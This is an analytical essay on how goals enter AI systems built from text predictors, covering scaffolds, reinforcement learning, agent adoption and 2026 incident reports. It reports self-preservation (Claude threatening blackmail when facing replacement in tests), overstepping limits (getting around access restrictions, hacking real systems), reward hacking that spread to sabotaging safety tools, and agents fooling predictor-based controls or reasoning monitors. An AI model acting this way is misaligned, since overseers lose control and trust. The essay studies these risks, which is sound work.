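Scientist AI is still largely a set of requirements. The rest of the design depends on marking data across a huge variety of text, and Bengio and colleagues have no finished algorithm for doing this. Their claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, because it might already have learned human drives, so developers would lose the easiest source of a rich world model. Bengio and colleagues do suggest retraining an existing model on marked data as an experiment, to see whether it becomes safer and reasons better.

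They also concede that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it internally represents as true. The Explainer helps because it has to put its reasons into words, and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. But a network may represent things it can't express in words, possibly including a dangerous plan.

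The largest gap arises when someone builds the predictor into an agent. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the risks, and fixed rules decide whether to go ahead, ask a human or stop. The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not goals in the agent or deliberate attempts to fool the predictor. An agent that kept revising its proposal until one passed would in effect be searching for the predictor's mistakes, as the planner on the Wall task did with its world model. *AI Safety* therefore recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

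Developers commonly restrain a language model during reinforcement learning by penalising it for departing from a trusted predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, found a similar weakness in this method. If the predictor is Bayesian, the penalty doesn't reliably control a capable agent. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor is uncertain what a trusted person would do, so it has to give some probability to strange actions. If it gives one of them a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty for always taking that action is only about 7 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), and a large enough reward will outweigh that.

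## How do goals enter a system that began as a predictor?

Almost nobody uses a language model as a pure predictor. Developers start with a network trained to predict text, then give it instructions, connect it to other software and train it further until it does useful work. Goals can enter at any of these points, and how a goal got in determines what someone would have to change to remove it.

| How the goal enters | Where the objective is | How long it lasts |
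|---|---|---|
| The model continues text as a character with a goal would | In the text so far | Until the text points to a different character |
| A scaffold keeps asking for the next step towards a goal | In the program's instructions | Until someone edits or stops the program |
| Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes | In the model's weights | Until further training changes them |
| Developers and buyers prefer systems that act | In people's choices about what to build and keep | As long as those preferences last |

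### Characters with goals

A text predictor given the first half of a tenant's letter demanding a deposit back will write a second half that presses the claim, and the same network will argue the other side if given the start of the landlord's reply. "Simulators" would attribute the goal in each letter to the character the network is simulating.

A user can also get goal-directed text by describing success in advance. After the words "The landlord repaired the boiler the next day, because the tenant had written:", a good predictor will favour the kind of letter that gets boilers repaired. This is the Decision Transformer's method carried out with an English prompt, and it needs no new training or code.

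Developers make one character permanent by training the model on conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers. The model then plays that assistant even when the prompt doesn't describe one, so part of the objective is now stored in the weights.

Unwanted characters may come from the original training text. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, learned that it was about to be replaced, and often threatened to reveal an executive's affair. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now believes the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer make such threats. If Anthropic is right, Claude did what AIs in such stories do when someone threatens to switch them off,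 and didn't need any reward for surviving. But training on tasks that a model can't finish once it is off might produce the same behaviour, and we can't tell from the blackmail alone which explanation is correct.

### A loop around the model

A scaffold turns a model's answers into actions by repeating a few steps:

1. The program sends the model a goal, a record of what has happened so far and a request for the next action.
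2. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a command.
3. The program carries it out and adds the result to the record.
4. The program asks again, until the model reports that it has finished or the program reaches a limit.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on how little separates a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers could leave out the instruction to act, but anyone with access to the tool can also add it.

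The loop makes the system persistent even if the model isn't. After a failure, the program tells the model that the last attempt didn't work and prompts it for a next step, and the model only has to suggest something sensible. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the system will succeed within ten attempts about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), with no change to the network.

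The influence of a goal written into a scaffold can fade as the agent's context grows. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions, then pressured them towards competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context. An agent that has spent hours doing one thing may keep doing it partly because that is the most predictable continuation.

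### What reinforcement learning changes

Training a predictor and training by reinforcement use nearly the same formula:

Prediction: change in weights ∝ ∇ log p(text from the training data)

Reinforcement: change in weights ∝ R × ∇ log p(text the model wrote)

The symbol ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make the text more probable. For prediction, this is the same as reducing the log loss, −log p. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and R is a reward for what the text led to. This rule is called the policy gradient. Practical versions subtract an average reward from R, so outputs with worse results than usual become less probable.

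The effect of R is easiest to see when the model has only two options. Suppose 20 percent of the tenants' letters in an archive are firm and the rest are polite. Firm letters get the boiler repaired 60 percent of the time and polite ones 30 percent. If p is the model's current probability of writing a firm letter, prediction pushes the log-odds of a firm letter by 0.2 − p on average, and reinforcement pushes them by p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.3).

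| Current probability of a firm letter | Push from prediction | Push from reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | +0.048 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.075 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | +0.027 |

Prediction training teaches the model to write firm letters 20 percent of the time, because that is how often tenants wrote them. Reinforcement increases that share until the model writes almost nothing but firm letters. If landlords began to respond better to politeness, further reinforcement would make the model favor polite letters, while more prediction training on the same archive would leave the share of firm letters at 20 percent.

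When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reward applies to the reasoning too. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so rewarding a successful answer raises the probability of every word that led to it, including "that failed, so try another way". This training can strengthen useful search habits, such as comparing options and checking results. It will also strengthen cheating if cheating scores as well as an honest solution.

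The outcome that training rewards may be as immediate as a reader's opinion. Bengio and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots helpful, rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. They argue that this pressures models to steer people instead of answering honestly. A model that flatters its users has learned to produce an effect on them, even if it doesn't plan beyond the conversation.

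Anthropic studied the effects of such training directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers took a model trained to predict text, gave it information about how to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to.

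Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented this wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat. When cheating was forbidden, rewarding it seems to have made the model more like a dishonest character in general, because such a character would cheat. Cheating that was allowed implied nothing about the character's honesty. Goals from imitation and goals from reward can therefore be hard to separate, because reinforcement often selects among behaviours that the model has already learned through prediction.

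Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model worse. In September 2026, Anthropic looked for the source of a fault it calls biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on. Adding training tasks designed to teach good behaviour made the fault rarer on a separate test. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the tasks reward, which developers don't always know.

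### Why people choose agents

Gwern's essay argues that developers will keep turning tools into agents even if tools are safer. One reason is that customers usually want a result more than advice about how to get it. Gwern cites YouTube, which switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by REINFORCE, the policy-gradient rule described above.

Waiting for people also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose a model takes 10 seconds to choose each action and a person takes 50 seconds to approve it. Removing the person makes the system six times as fast. If a new model takes 1 second, removing the person makes the system 51 times as fast. People may also stop contributing much to the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, according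 to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues, more unusually, that agents will be better at answering questions. A system that can decide what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that must take whatever it is given. In medicine, for example, a trial that researchers can stop early when the results are clear may need only a fraction of the patients. Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to just answer. This assumes that the agent has learned when acting won't help.

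This argument supports agency in choosing what to compute and what evidence to gather better than it supports agency in acting on the world, and Scientist AI depends on keeping the two separate. Prediction from fixed data still provides much of what a model knows, and Gwern accepts that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. It is better suited to control once a system already knows a lot.

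The forecast about what people would build has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. In the hacking exercises that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, single runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, far too long for a person to approve every step. Reasoning models also support part of the argument about intelligence, since they do better on hard problems partly by deciding what to try next.

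A tool's advice may also favour turning it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool asked for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and possibly the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could recommend this plan because it scores highest, even if the tool has no interest in acting.

### How hard do models try?

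A model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They tested models on building with blocks, first measuring how well each model did the component tasks, such as estimating heights with a noisy measuring tool. From this they worked out what the model should achieve if it used those abilities fully, and compared that with what it did:

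goal-directedness = (actual result − result of acting at random) ÷ (result its abilities allow − result of acting at random)

For example, if random building gives a tower of 10 centimetres, and a model builds one of 25 centimetres when its abilities allow 30, it scores 0.75. A model could lose points by measuring each block once when it could have averaged several measurements.

Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. This suggests that how hard a model pursues a goal is partly a property of the model, even when the user chooses the goal. The measure doesn't show whether a model has goals nobody gave it. A low score could mean that the model was pursuing something else or that it was careless.

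### Persistence, or a goal of the model's own?

By 2026, developers were more worried about models trying too hard. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, such as getting around limits on its access to data. The company says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", its term for Claude finding a way past a limit instead of giving up when it can't finish a task in the intended way.

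Some of the cases look more like carelessness about what was real than determination. In one, a small model was supposed to make up example tasks on web pages and perform them, and it sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the model was apparently producing example content, "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal". Anthropic added that further analysis might change its view.

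Unclear instructions contributed to the failures. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says Anthropic thinks clearly stating the permitted targets and actions might have prevented some of them. But people give AI systems ambiguous tasks every day, so the company doesn't treat better instructions as a complete solution.

The September assessment, which covered four more serious incidents, provides better evidence about goals. In each incident, a model doing a hacking exercise had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. The researchers also restarted some runs partway through with altered evidence. When they added clues that the attack was unauthorised,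 Claude Opus 4.7 continued it much less often. Claude Mythos 5 barely changed its actions when given stronger hints that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

These findings fit persistence on a given task much better than a hidden goal, but they don't show that everything driving the behaviour came from the user. In the warehouse example, the robot's choice of plan depended on how much weight its objective gave to damage, but someone who asks for a delivery normally specifies only the destination. Similarly, a user gives Claude a task, and training largely determines how much harm or rule-breaking Claude will accept to finish it. If training gives these too little weight, the model can do damage in every task, even though it has no project of its own.

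Some evidence also suggests that models can have goals of their own. In case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic describes models acting on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, influencing an evaluation or steering a human colleague. Persistence can't explain these cases, because the actions didn't serve the assigned task. The researchers collected the cases as examples of particular dangers, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They also don't establish whether a motive such as protecting another model lasts beyond the situation that prompted it.

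### The agent may be the whole system

A model in a scaffold may have no preference about what happens, yet the model and scaffold together may keep working towards an outcome until they reach it. Someone who examined only the model's inputs and outputs would see sensible answers to questions about what to do next, even while the whole system was getting past one obstacle after another. Both sides of the debate about such systems can accept this description, but they disagree about how much safety comes from keeping the goal outside the network.

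On the optimistic view, the operator can read the goal in the program's instructions, replace it in a minute, record every action and require approval for the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues want AI systems to work this way, with any agency located in code that people can audit. If the model itself doesn't care about the goal, it also has no reason to resist a new one.

Pessimists reply that the goal won't stay outside the model. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers can't make them docile just by wanting it. This could happen through the policy gradient. When developers train a model inside a scaffold and reward completed tasks, R measures whether the whole system succeeded, but the update changes the model's weights, so training builds whatever helped the system succeed into the model.

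What training builds into a model should depend on what the training tasks have in common. If a model trains on thousands of tasks with different goals, a fixed desire for any one goal would hurt its performance on the others, so training should favour taking the goal from the instructions. But getting past obstacles and scoring well help in nearly all the tasks, so a model could learn to value these regardless of the instructions. It would then be easy to change the system's goal but hard to change how it pursues that goal, much like the system in Anthropic's reports.

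Christiano's test of giving the same system a different goal can help show what training has built in. If the system pursues the new goal with the same disregard for restrictions, the disregard probably comes from the model. If it quietly keeps working towards the old goal, or keeps protecting another model whatever its task, the model has a goal that editing the instructions won't remove.

A written record of goals and reasons also helps less if the reasons are unreliable. During its incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later gave the transcript to new monitors that read a model's reasoning and look for reckless behaviour. These monitors would have missed the incident because, based on the model's reasoning, they also judged that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions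 as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.
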